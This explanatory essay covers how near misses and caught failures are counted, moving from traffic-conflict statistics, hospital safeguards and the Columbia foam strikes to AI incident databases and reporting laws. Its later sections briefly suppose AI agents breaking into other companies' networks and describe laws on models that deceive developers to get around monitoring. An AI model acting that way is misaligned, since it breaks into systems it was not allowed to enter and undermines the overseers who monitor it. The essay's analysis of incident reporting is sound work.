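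Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events more extreme than any on record, such as a flood higher than any a town has seen. Applied to roads, it uses the pattern of close encounters to estimate how often the time to collision will reach zero. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), which applies the theory to overtaking, credits Songchitruksa and Tarko with an important early study in 2006. They estimated right-angle crashes at city junctions from the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. According to the 2018 paper, the advantages of extreme value theory include needing neither a fixed ratio of conflicts to accidents nor any accident data.

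*Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) describes two ways to choose which encounters to use. Researchers can divide the observations into equal blocks, such as hours, and use only the closest encounter in each. Or they can use every encounter closer than some threshold, which keeps more of the data when several close calls happen in the same block.

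With the threshold version, researchers fit a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the conflicts. If the threshold is u seconds, the probability that a conflict ends in contact is:

q = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ measures how far below the threshold conflicts typically go, and ξ is the shape of the tail. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes q = e^(−u/σ). If ξ is positive, very close encounters are more common than this, and if it is negative, they are rarer. A sufficiently negative ξ means that vehicles never get closer than a certain limit, and q is zero. To predict the number of crashes, the researchers multiply q by the number of conflicts and scale up from the time they observed to the time they care about:

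expected crashes = q × conflicts observed × (period of interest ÷ period observed)

Suppose a camera records 1,000 conflicts below 1.5 seconds in a week, and σ is 0.15 seconds. The table shows the predicted crashes per year for different values of ξ.

| Shape of the tail (ξ) | Probability that a conflict ends in contact | Predicted crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.05 | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 |
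| 0 | about 1 in 22,000 | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | about 1 in 3,300 | 16 |
| 0.10 | about 1 in 1,000 | 51 |

With 1,000 conflicts, the estimate of ξ has a margin of error of about 0.06, so if the estimate is zero, the data can't rule out −0.05 or 0.05. The prediction also depends on σ. Errors in the two estimates partly cancel out, but the prediction could still be more than ten times too high or too low. A few weeks of video would reduce this uncertainty considerably, but most of the conflicts are nowhere near contact, and the prediction depends on a part of the curve where there may be no observations.

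For this reason, the predictions need checking against real crashes. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues (2018) and Ali and colleagues (2023) as evidence that extreme value methods predict crash frequency more accurately than regression models do, but a method can beat regression and still be far off. A stronger test would compare predicted and recorded crashes at the same junctions. If a junction had 12 crashes in five years, its true rate would probably be between 1.2 and 4.2 a year. That range is narrow enough to reject predictions of 0.05 or 16, but not to choose between 2 and 3. Researchers would also have to find unreported minor crashes, because the formula predicts all contacts between vehicles. To convert contacts into expected harm, they would need a separate estimate of the proportion of contacts that injure someone.

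*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (June 2026) applies the threshold version to conflicts from a computer simulation of traffic. Simulation could let engineers compare road designs before building them. But the result then depends on both the shape of the tail and whether simulated drivers behave like real ones in the last second before a crash. Their behavior in that second may be unrealistic even if the simulation reproduces ordinary traffic very well.

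All of these methods assume that conflicts and crashes lie on the same scale. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) makes this assumption explicit, treating conflicts as extreme events and collisions as the most extreme of them. Because a two-metre gap is normal in a car park but alarming on a motorway, the paper compares each encounter with others in the same situation. A conflict of intensity 100 is closer than any we would expect to see in 100 such encounters.

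This helps with differences between places, but the assumption can still fail if crashes happen in a different way from conflicts. The assumption is a version of the common-cause hypothesis that researchers can use to calculate a number. Most conflicts probably involve drivers who are awake and brake a little late, whereas a driver who has fallen asleep doesn't brake at all. Suppose that sleeping drivers cause five dangerous encounters a year at a junction, and half of them end in a crash, or 2.5 crashes a year. A camera that records for one week has only about a 10% chance of catching one of these encounters. The curve will describe the 1,000 late brakers and may correctly predict that they hardly ever crash, but it won't account for the sleeping drivers.

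## When does a caught failure count as an accident prevented?

Suppose that a beam slips from a crane on each of two building sites. On the first it drops into a safety net. The second has no net, and the beam lands a metre from a worker. Both sites will log a near miss, but only the first has a safeguard to credit. To work out how much harm the net averted, an analyst needs two probabilities:

harm averted = (p₀ − p₁) × h

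p₀ is the probability of harm without the safeguard, p₁ is the probability with it, and h is the size of the harm. If somebody is under the crane 5% of the time and the net always holds, the net averted 0.05 deaths. On the second site, p₀ and p₁ are both 5%, so nothing averted any harm, and the next beam is just as likely to kill someone.

The net on the first site saved no one when it caught this beam, because nobody was standing under it. But the foreman can't know where people will be standing when the next beam slips, so he should use the average danger of a slipping beam to decide whether nets are worth having.

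Some researchers count only the second site's event as a near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, restrict the term to good outcomes that depended on chance and exclude last-minute rescues. By their definition, a count of near misses includes only events in which no safeguard prevented an accident.

### Later barriers

Most safeguards are one of several in a row. Suppose that a hospital's prescribing software stops 1,000 prescriptions in a year. Pharmacists find that 20% of them, or 200, were real hazards, meaning that they would have injured the patient if nobody had stepped in. The other 800 were false alarms. If the software had let the 200 through, a pharmacist, a nurse or the patient would have noticed 95% of them. The remaining 5% would have caused injuries:

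injuries averted = 1,000 × 0.20 × (1 − 0.95) = 10

So the software averted about 10 injuries, not 1,000. If the 800 false alarms delayed anyone's medicine, the hospital should also subtract the harm those delays caused.

The answer depends heavily on the 95% figure. If later checks would have stopped 90% of the hazards, the software prevented 20 injuries, and if they would have stopped 99%, it prevented two. A hospital that knows only that 10% to 30% of the alarms were real, and that later checks stop 90% to 98% of hazards, can conclude that the software prevented between 2 and 30 injuries.

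The hospital could estimate the 95% by checking how many of the errors that got past the software were stopped by staff. But those errors may be unusually subtle, in which case the estimate would understate how often staff stop ordinary ones. The hospital could instead plant harmless dummy errors of the kind the software usually catches and count how many staff catch.

Calculating the 95% from the performance of each check alone would be risky. Three checks that each stop 63% of errors will together stop 95% if they fail independently. If all three miss the same prescriptions, perhaps because each relies on the same wrong weight in the patient's record, they will stop only 63%. In that case, the software would have averted 74 injuries.

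Two safeguards can also be credited with preventing the same injury. Without any checks, the 200 hazards would have caused 200 injuries. The software alone would have prevented all 200, and the later checks alone would have prevented 190. If both departments put these figures in their annual reports, the hospital's total will be 390 prevented injuries, although only 200 were possible. Crediting the software with 10 avoids this double counting because it includes only the injuries that the later checks would have missed.

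### When people rely on the safeguard

Doctors who know that software checks their doses may check them less carefully themselves. The hospital then has to compare its injuries with those it would have had with no software and more careful doctors.

Suppose doctors using the software write 250 hazardous prescriptions a year, and the software catches 200 of them and misses 50. Later checks miss 5% of those 50, causing 2.5 injuries on average. The table shows how much harm the software averts, depending on how many hazardous prescriptions the same doctors would write without it.

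| Hazardous prescriptions without the software | Injuries without it | Injuries with it | Injuries averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

In the last row the software does slightly more harm than good, although its log shows the same 200 real catches as in the first. For this to happen, the doctors would have to become more than six times as error-prone, which seems unlikely. It seems more plausible that the nurses would relax. If they and the other later checkers stopped 75% of hazards instead of 95%, the 50 missed prescriptions would cause 12.5 injuries, cancelling the entire benefit in the first row. The log of catches wouldn't show either change, but the hospital could find out by introducing the software on some randomly chosen wards first and comparing injuries.

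### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a safeguard has faced 300 independent hazards and caught every one. If it misses a share m of hazards, the chance of such a run is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when m is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n after n successes and no failures.

A miss rate of 1% may still be too high. At that rate, a safeguard against 10,000 hazards a year could miss 100 of them. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 catches in a row.

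The rule also assumes that people notice every miss. If they notice only half, the upper bound after 300 catches rises to about 2%, and if they notice a tenth, it rises to about 9%. If they notice none, there is no upper bound. Many logs are close to this last case because they list only what the safeguard caught, so any safeguard would have a perfect record in them.

Planted hazards solve this problem. An airport that hides 300 dummy weapons in luggage knows exactly how many its screeners missed. A company can likewise test a monitor on staged misbehaviour by an AI agent. The hazards also have to be varied, because 300 copies of one knife mainly test whether screeners can spot that knife.

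### How people judge near misses

People tend to find near misses more reassuring than they should. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, had students and NASA employees and contractors rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure. *The fair reward problem* treats such credit for good luck as a general fault in how people hand out rewards, and proposes adjusting results for the risks someone took.

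The next experiments tested whether near misses change what people do. In one, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. The danger felt smaller to them, even if they had not lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

Similar experiments with hurricanes and floods found that people who had been through a near miss took fewer precautions, such as buying flood insurance or evacuating. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), this was true of both professional risk experts and the public. Mood may partly explain the effect. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses*, which reports two experiments with 51 and 104 people, found that players felt luckier after a wheel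 of fortune stopped close to a big penalty.

How a near miss is described affects whether people take precautions. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told some participants about an earlier hurricane that had done no harm, others about one with conspicuous bad effects, and a third group nothing. The first group was less likely to take protective measures than either of the others. Dillon and Tinsley call the first kind of near miss "resilient", because it suggests that the system can cope, and the second "vulnerable", because it suggests that disaster almost happened. Sandman (2014), a risk communication specialist, notes that even a vulnerable near miss only returns people to the level of caution they would have had with no information. A safety manager who circulates stories of narrow escapes may therefore not make people more cautious,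 and may make them less cautious if the stories emphasize that no harm was done.

These are mostly hypothetical decisions, and real evacuations have not always followed the pattern. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. South Carolinians evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the needless evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions.

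Sandman also argues that it can be rational to find near misses reassuring. If a worker already knows that one in ten near misses with a tank ends in an explosion, another near miss is a warning. If he has no idea of the proportion, hundreds of near misses without an explosion are good evidence that the proportion is low. Sandman thinks safety professionals usually know the proportion and everyone else usually doesn't, which would explain why the two groups misunderstand each other, though he hasn't found a study that tests this.

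The same near misses can reasonably be read as a warning or as reassurance, because a near miss raises the estimate of how often the hazard occurs and lowers the estimate of how often it ends in harm. Whether the estimated overall risk rises or falls depends on which of those two estimates was less certain beforehand.

### The foam strikes before Columbia

NASA had to interpret this kind of evidence for more than 20 years. During space shuttle launches, pieces of insulating foam often broke off the external fuel tank and hit the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew. On January 16, 2003, a large piece struck Columbia's left wing. The orbiter broke up on its way home two weeks later, killing all seven astronauts.

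The space shuttle's original design rules did not allow the external tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew, and engineers had built the orbiter's heat shield to withstand only very slight impacts. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found photographic evidence of lost foam on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. Orbiters returned safely with an average of 143 marks in their tiles, and NASA staff gradually came to treat foam loss as a repair job between flights rather than a danger to the flight.

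In October 2002, a piece about 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off the bipod ramp, a block of foam where the orbiter joins the tank, and hit one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the foam loss as an anomaly, which would have required someone to resolve it, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. Managers decided against this and gave the tank's engineers a deadline that slipped until after Columbia's flight. According to a briefing slide for the next launch, foam had not caused dangerous damage "in 112 flights (including 3 known flights with bipod ramp foam loss)".

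By the rule of three, 112 flights without a foam disaster are consistent with a risk as high as 2.7% per flight, or about 1 in 37. The three harmless bipod losses are much weaker evidence. The rule doesn't work for such small numbers, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 63% on the chance that a bipod loss destroys the orbiter. Six harmless losses, the number that had actually occurred, would have lowered that bound only to 39%.

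NASA also underestimated how often the ramp lost foam. Its headquarters safety office put the chance that the area would not shed foam again at 99%. The Board found seven losses, including Columbia's, on the 72 flights with usable images, or about 10%. NASA had overlooked two of the seven until the Board made it recheck the images. In its estimate, the safety office had also left out earlier losses, ignored the lack of images from some flights, and treated the right-hand ramp as equally likely to lose foam, though no one had ever seen it do so.

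The harmless strikes would not have justified flying, even if they were counted as evidence of safety. Someone who began with no idea how dangerous a bipod loss was, and considered every probability equally likely, would have put the chance that the next loss would destroy the shuttle at 1 in 8 after six harmless ones. Since losses occurred on 10% of flights, foam from this one ramp would then destroy about one flight in 80. The estimate is crude because the pieces differed in size and in where they hit, but it is high enough that a manager who learned from every safe landing could still have concluded that the foam was an emergency.

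A clearer warning had come in December 1988, when debris from a booster hit Atlantis. The orbiter landed with 707 marks and a missing tile. A thick aluminium plate covering an antenna lay beneath the missing tile, and the mission's commander told the Board that the heat might have burned through without it. The plate worked as a barrier, but nobody had put it there to protect the orbiter from debris, so this escape doesn't count in favour of NASA's safeguards in the formula for harm averted.

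Sandman warns that after an accident, investigators nearly always find near misses that look like warnings, while nobody catalogues the ones that led to nothing. This is a reasonable objection to the Board's description of the 1988 and 2002 strikes as "strong signals". But people at NASA had considered debris dangerous before anyone died. After Columbia's first flight in 1981, which left more than 300 tiles needing replacement, engineers said they would have struggled to clear the shuttle for launch if they had known about the debris in advance. The evidence since then had not shown them wrong to worry.

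Leaders also affect what counts as a near miss at NASA. A study of unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010 found that staff recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety and the project's significance, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

NASA could learn from the loss of Columbia because there were people left to investigate it. That might not be possible after a catastrophe that killed everyone, and some philosophers think this changes what we can infer from the fact that no such catastrophe has happened. Nuclear close calls often come up in their debate.

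In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm and told his superiors so. People often credit him with preventing a nuclear war, but his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and order a launch. Even so, if his judgment lowered by only one percentage point the chance of a war that would have killed 100 million people, it averted a million expected deaths.

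Suppose the world has had 20 such close calls, and each had the same chance, q, of ending in a war that killed everyone. The chance of surviving all 20 is about 12% if q is 10%, and about 82% if q is 1%. By ordinary reasoning, our survival is evidence for the lower figure, because it is nearly seven times as likely if that figure is right.

The argument from observer selection contradicts this. Only survivors can examine the record, so whatever q was, they are certain to find that no close call killed everyone. If the record would look equally clean for any value of q, we can't use it to estimate q. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who developed the idea in a 2010 paper, called the range of catastrophes hidden from us in this way the "anthropic shadow".

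The shadow would affect estimates of q much more than counts of close calls. If dangerous alarms arise at a steady rate and each has a 10% chance of ending the world, survivors will on average count only 10% fewer alarms than expected from that rate. They can learn how often alarms happen but, on this view, not how likely each one was to end the world.

One objection uses an example from the philosopher John Leslie. A prisoner faces a firing squad of 50 expert marksmen, and all of them miss. It would be sensible for him to suspect that they missed on purpose. His survival is evidence about the marksmen even though he could not have lived to observe the alternative. Teruji Thomas similarly argues that the anthropic shadow does not bias estimates of risk as its proponents claim.

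The answer depends on whether our existence counts as evidence. If it does, we should compare 12% with 82% and favour the lower q. If we take our existence for granted and consider only what an existing observer would see, both figures become 100%, which favours neither value of q. The firing squad case is a strong reason to count our existence as evidence, because taking survival for granted there leads to an absurd conclusion, and it isn't obvious why a nuclear close call should be different.

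The argument also applies less to nuclear war than to some other catastrophes, because most nuclear wars would probably leave many survivors to record them. The absence of such a war since 1945 is therefore informative even for someone who accepts the argument about extinction.

But the evidence would be weak even without an anthropic shadow. After 20 close calls and no war, the 95% upper bound on q, the probability that a close call leads to war, is about 14%, and the real alarms differed so much that it is doubtful whether they should share one q. An analyst could do better by working out what else would have had to go wrong in each case, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactors. For Petrov's alarm, the analyst would have to estimate how his superiors would have reacted to a report of an attack, and there is no tested model of that.

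## What do public counts of AI incidents measure?

Two public collections try to count the harm that AI systems do worldwide. The AI Incident Database opened in November 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly rich countries, runs the other, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both get nearly all their cases from the news, so an event is usually counted only if somebody notices it and a journalist writes about it.

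### What the databases let in

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes the AI Incident Database, which McGregor modelled partly on aviation's accident records. People submit links to articles, and editors group articles about the same event under one incident number. Incident 3, for example, had 18 articles about the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8. McGregor notes that incidents with more articles are typically more damaging, more sensational or both. Incidents that get any coverage probably differ from those that get none in the same way.

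The editors' guide of the AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. Near misses therefore qualify, but the database will contain few of them, because an unwanted action that a company's monitor stopped seldom makes the news. The guide also says that the database records allegations and that its editors don't rule on every factual claim.

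Risks that haven't yet produced an event go into a separate category, which McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed calling "issues" in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. They had at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, but no known case of it misidentifying a Palestinian. They could list the system as an issue immediately, and a single misidentification would make it an incident.

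The OECD uses software instead of editors to classify news about AI. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. An incident is an event in which an AI system led to harm, and a hazard is one that could plausibly lead to harm.

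Near misses have no category of their own in this scheme. Most would count as hazards, but that category also includes many events in which nothing went wrong. For example, the OECD monitor classified a story about the development and funding of AI-enabled weapons as a hazard. So its count of hazards can't serve as a count of near misses.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but notes that there was still no agreed definition in July 2025. If a self-driving car stops a few centimetres from a cyclist and a newspaper reports it, the event is an incident in one database and a hazard in the other.

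Researchers who use these records can further blur the line between harm and near harm. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 incidents by type of harm. When an article didn't establish whether anyone had suffered harm, they assumed the worst case. For example, a chatbot had persuaded a user to have their dog put down, and they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong. This is a sensible way to map what can go wrong, but it means the 499 incidents include unconfirmed harms. They also warn that reporting bias may disguise how common each type of harm is.

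### Why the totals rise

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The yearly count was under 100 before 2022. The OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326 a month. The OECD's software therefore finds almost as many incidents in an average month as the AI Incident Database's editors accepted in all of 2025.

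Some of the growth in reported incidents must come from greater use of AI. TIME also attributes part of it to increased media coverage. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This fits the idea that the press is writing more about AI, but the share would also fall if failures were increasing and other AI news were increasing faster.

Changes in the rules also affect the totals. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as "adaptive", with a growing set of rules for accepting or rejecting reports. The OECD replaced its classification method in November 2024 and then began relabelling older cases to match. Until the relabelling is finished, differences between counts from before and after the change will partly reflect the switch in classification software.

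The treatment of repeated events matters even more. McGregor and colleagues realised that editors could never process every failure of a widely used model, so they introduced the "variant", an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already listed. If a chatbot gave 1,000 people the same dangerous medical advice, the editors could record one incident and up to 999 variants, and the yearly total would rise by one. The total is therefore closer to a count of newsworthy *kinds* of failure than of failures. It suits a product manager who wants to know what can go wrong, but it greatly understates how often things go wrong.

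The OECD's software can overcount events. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to show up as a separate event, so a scandal that stays in the news for a month could be counted several times.

A survey offers a partial check, because it doesn't depend on journalists. The AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey asked organisations whether they had had an AI incident, and 8% said yes in both 2024 and 2025. Among that 8%, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. So incidents seem to have become more frequent, but mainly at the kind of organisations that already had them. These organisations may also have become better at noticing incidents. And a business survey will miss most victims of faked-video scams, who often appear in the news.

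### Old events and new entries

The AI Incident Database numbers incidents in the order editors add them, so the numbers show how fast it is growing. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, gives the ranges of incident numbers in a series of roundups. The table uses Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, and two instalments from 2026. The range for February to April is the gap between the two 2026 instalments.

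| Period | Incident numbers | New entries |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |

The number of new entries rose by 36% in the summer of 2026, after three flat quarters. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that some of the 148 new entries came from working through older reporting or from more systematic searches for cases that had piled up. An unknown part of the increase therefore reflects the editors' search effort rather than more dangerous AI systems.

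Sorting incidents by the date they happened would help, and the database stores that date. But recent months would then look safer than they were, because some of their incidents have not yet reached the editors. The AI Index notes that totals for past years keep changing for this reason.

The same problem affects companies' announcements about their own AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The date an agent breaks into someone else's computers can differ from the date the company finds out and the date it tells the public. Suppose a company's agents commit one such breach a month from January to July, and the company discovers all seven when it searches its old logs at the end of July, then announces them together. A chart by date of announcement would show no breaches for six months and seven in July, while a chart by date of event would show one every month.

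One announcement can also prompt others. When one company admits to a breach, its competitors have good reason to search their own logs, much as pilots reported more wrong-runway mistakes after the 2006 crash in Kentucky. Several companies might then announce breaches within weeks of each other even though the breaches were spread over a year. To tell whether breaches had become more common or companies had just searched more, we would need the date of every breach, how far back each company looked, whether it searched old logs as thoroughly as new ones, and the number of agent runs each month.

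### Incidents set against usage

Road safety researchers account for growing traffic by dividing deaths by distance driven. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, attempts something similar for the most capable AI models. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and the other contributors include people from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic.

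They built an incident index from four series:

- incidents in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI
- OpenAI's figures on notices it received under the EU's Digital Services Act, its own content moderation, and its reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and its reports to the same centre
- lawsuits that involve generative or frontier AI, 173 of them from 2023 to 2025

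The usage index combines the number of people who use ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, the number of messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which counts double. Trout and colleagues set both indices to 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 and the usage index was 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. They also compared some of the series in pairs.

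| Incidents | Usage | Period | Growth in incidents | Growth in usage | Incidents per unit of use at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident index | Usage index | 2023–2025 | 3.8 times | 19 times | 20% of the starting level |
| AI Incident Database | Companies' spending on models | 2023–2025 | about 2 times | 25 times | 9% |
| Lawsuits | Companies' spending on models | 2023–2025 | about 3 times | 25 times | 12% |
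| OpenAI's moderation figures | ChatGPT messages | 2024–2025 | 5.1 times | 5.8 times | 88% |

The last row is the only one that compares incidents and usage at the same company, and it shows by far the smallest improvement, 12% in one year. Trout and colleagues think OpenAI may have invested more in detection and so caught a larger share of violations, which would hide an improvement in safety. That could well be true, but the improvement in the second and third rows could equally come from journalists and lawyers being unable to keep up with the number of incidents. If companies spend 25 times as much on chatbots, newspapers won't run 25 times as many stories about chatbot errors, and the rule on variants would exclude many of the repeats from the total even if they did.

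Underreporting could explain the whole result if incidents grew as fast as usage while the probability of an incident being reported fell to about a fifth of its 2023 level, for example from 10% to 2%. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting affects the AI Incident Database much more than growing press attention does. They don't estimate the size of this effect, so a drop that large remains possible.

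The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions of the analysis that left out one or two series, so the fall doesn't depend on one odd source. It still may not be real, because leaving out one or two series wouldn't remove a bias that most of the sources share.

Some of the figures also don't fit the stated method. If four series average 3.77, removing one can't raise the average above 5.03, even if the removed series was zero. Yet the reported average without the AI Incident Database is 5.94. The usage index has the same problem. Missing data is a likely reason, since Anthropic published no figure for banned accounts and made no reports to the child protection centre in 2023, and later years can't be calculated as a multiple of zero. The direction of the result probably still holds, since the simple comparisons in the table point the same way, but the 80% figure deserves little trust.

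Trout and colleagues acknowledge that they have only three yearly data points and that the index does not distinguish "between near-misses and actual harms". A lawsuit over a death, a banned account and a blocked image all raise it. Trout and colleagues argue that including the harms that companies prevented makes their conclusion more cautious, because it inflates the number of incidents. But each series is measured relative to its own starting level, so prevented harms inflate the index's growth only if their share of the series rose. If they made up half of a series every year, for example, they would not affect its growth.

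A single company decision can also dominate this kind of data. When OpenAI dropped a feature that made shared conversations discoverable, it removed the links in bulk, and these removals made up more than 80% of its moderation actions in 2024. Trout and colleagues sensibly left them out. Smaller policy changes are harder to spot, and some probably still affect the figures.

Even if the ratio did fall by 80%, the number of incidents nearly quadrupled, and the harm people suffer depends on the number of incidents rather than the ratio. The worst incidents also seem to have become more serious. Trout and colleagues contrast a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful death cases of 2025. The index counts each case as one incident, so it ignores differences in severity, as an unweighted count of nuclear precursors does.

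### Bounds on what nobody reported

In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (February 2026), Srivastava and Sah ask how much more often an AI system's failures cause harm when the system acts without human approval. Incident databases over-represent conspicuous events, so Srivastava and Sah propose using bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski, which give the full range of answers that the missing cases would allow, but they don't calculate any bounds themselves.

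A simpler version shows how the bounds work. Suppose that 80% of the incidents in a database involve highly automated systems, and that a share ρ of all incidents never reached the database. At one extreme, none of the missing incidents involved such systems, and at the other, all of them did. The true share therefore lies between these limits:

0.8 × (1 − ρ) ≤ true share ≤ 0.8 × (1 − ρ) + ρ

| Share of incidents missing (ρ) | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
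|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 82% |
| 50% | 40% | 90% |
| 90% | 8% | 98% |

The method requires no assumptions about which incidents are missing, so it produces a wide range. In some studies of patients' records, hospital staff had failed to report more than 90% of adverse events. If AI incidents go unreported at a similar rate, we can learn almost nothing about the true share from the database. To narrow the range, researchers would have to assume something about the missing incidents or find a sample of them.

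Srivastava and Sah's second proposal is that companies log near misses, which they define as failures that someone or something caught before they took effect. They split expected loss into the probability of a failure, the probability that a failure leads to harm, and the size of the harm. Public databases can't provide the probability that a failure leads to harm, because they contain so few failures that did no damage.

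Their treatment of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software, shows what happens without such a log. They assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure would cause harm, and work backwards to a 98% chance that the software would fail. But this treats the actual loss as the average loss. The firm might have installed new software hundreds of times without trouble, and how often the process failed can't be estimated from one disaster.

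Another of their examples, with invented numbers, shows how to read a near-miss log. In it, an AI system decides 1,000 loan applications a month and gets 3% of them wrong.

| | Almost fully automated | With human review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions per month | 30 | 30 |
| Caught before they took effect | 4.5 | 25.5 |
| Took effect and caused harm | 25.5 | 4.5 |

The lender with human review has more than five times as many near misses and less than a fifth as much harm. A regulator who looked only at near misses would investigate the wrong lender. With both rows, the regulator could see that the two systems fail equally often and that the reviewers catch 85% of the failures.

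The example assumes that every wrong decision that takes effect does harm, but some borrowers who should have been refused will repay their loans. Those approvals are near misses too, and a log of caught failures would leave them out.

### What the law requires

Mandatory reporting could fill some of the gaps in the news, but the main laws concentrate on events that have already hurt somebody.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The law makes an exception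 for one kind of near miss. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring or controls, even if nobody was hurt, when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 covered more near misses than California's law, including events such as stolen model weights or a model acting on its own, if they gave evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

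The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious damage to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report these incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Once that part of the Act applies, providers of high-risk systems, such as some medical and hiring software, will have to report them to national authorities, normally within 15 days. The Act's definition closely resembles the OECD's definition of an incident and leaves out what the OECD would call hazards.

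Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's network, looks around and leaves without damaging anything. Its developer would probably have no duty to report this under the EU's definition. In California, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. The public would hear about it if the developer or the other company chose to disclose it. A count of official reports will therefore miss many of the events that people could learn from with the least harm.

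### A confidential system for AI

Trout and colleagues propose two reporting channels. Companies would have to disclose severe AI incidents, as listed American companies already must with serious cyberattacks. For everything else, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes technical standards, would run a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on aviation's ASRS. NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, so it couldn't punish those that report mistakes, just as NASA can't punish those who report to ASRS. McGregor and colleagues had made a related suggestion in 2022, that governments waive penalties for companies that disclose an event first and settle its classification later.

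The comparison with aviation is imperfect, however, because ASRS attracts reports partly by protecting pilots' licences, and an engineer at an AI company has no licence to lose. Her main worry is that her employer might dismiss or sue her for revealing its secrets, and a government's promise not to fine the company wouldn't protect her from that. She would need a law that shields employees, and the company would need assurance that lawyers couldn't obtain its reports for lawsuits.

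Anonymity would also be harder to achieve. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 80% of business deployments depend on just three model providers. If NIST removed the company's name from a report about an unusual failure, readers could often guess it from the details, and removing the details too would leave little to learn from. This objection is strongest for failures inside the big developers and weaker for the thousands of firms that use their models, whose reports would be harder to trace to a single company.

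Others may object that confidentiality would let companies hide embarrassing failures from the public. The two-channel design addresses this for severe incidents, but the company will usually be the first to judge which incidents are severe. Confidential records can also go unused, as the radar data from around Reagan National did before the 2025 collision.

Denmark's aviation law made reporting both confidential and compulsory, and reports from air traffic controllers rose 65-fold in a year. A similar law for AI might produce an equally large rise. Journalists might well describe it as a surge in dangerous AI unless they knew in advance that the law was meant to increase reporting.

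## What do AI developers' counts of caught failures show?

AI developers catch some of their models' failures with their own filters, monitors and testers, and several publish the counts. To interpret these counts, we need to know the detector's recall (the share of real failures it catches) and its precision (the share of its alarms that are real).

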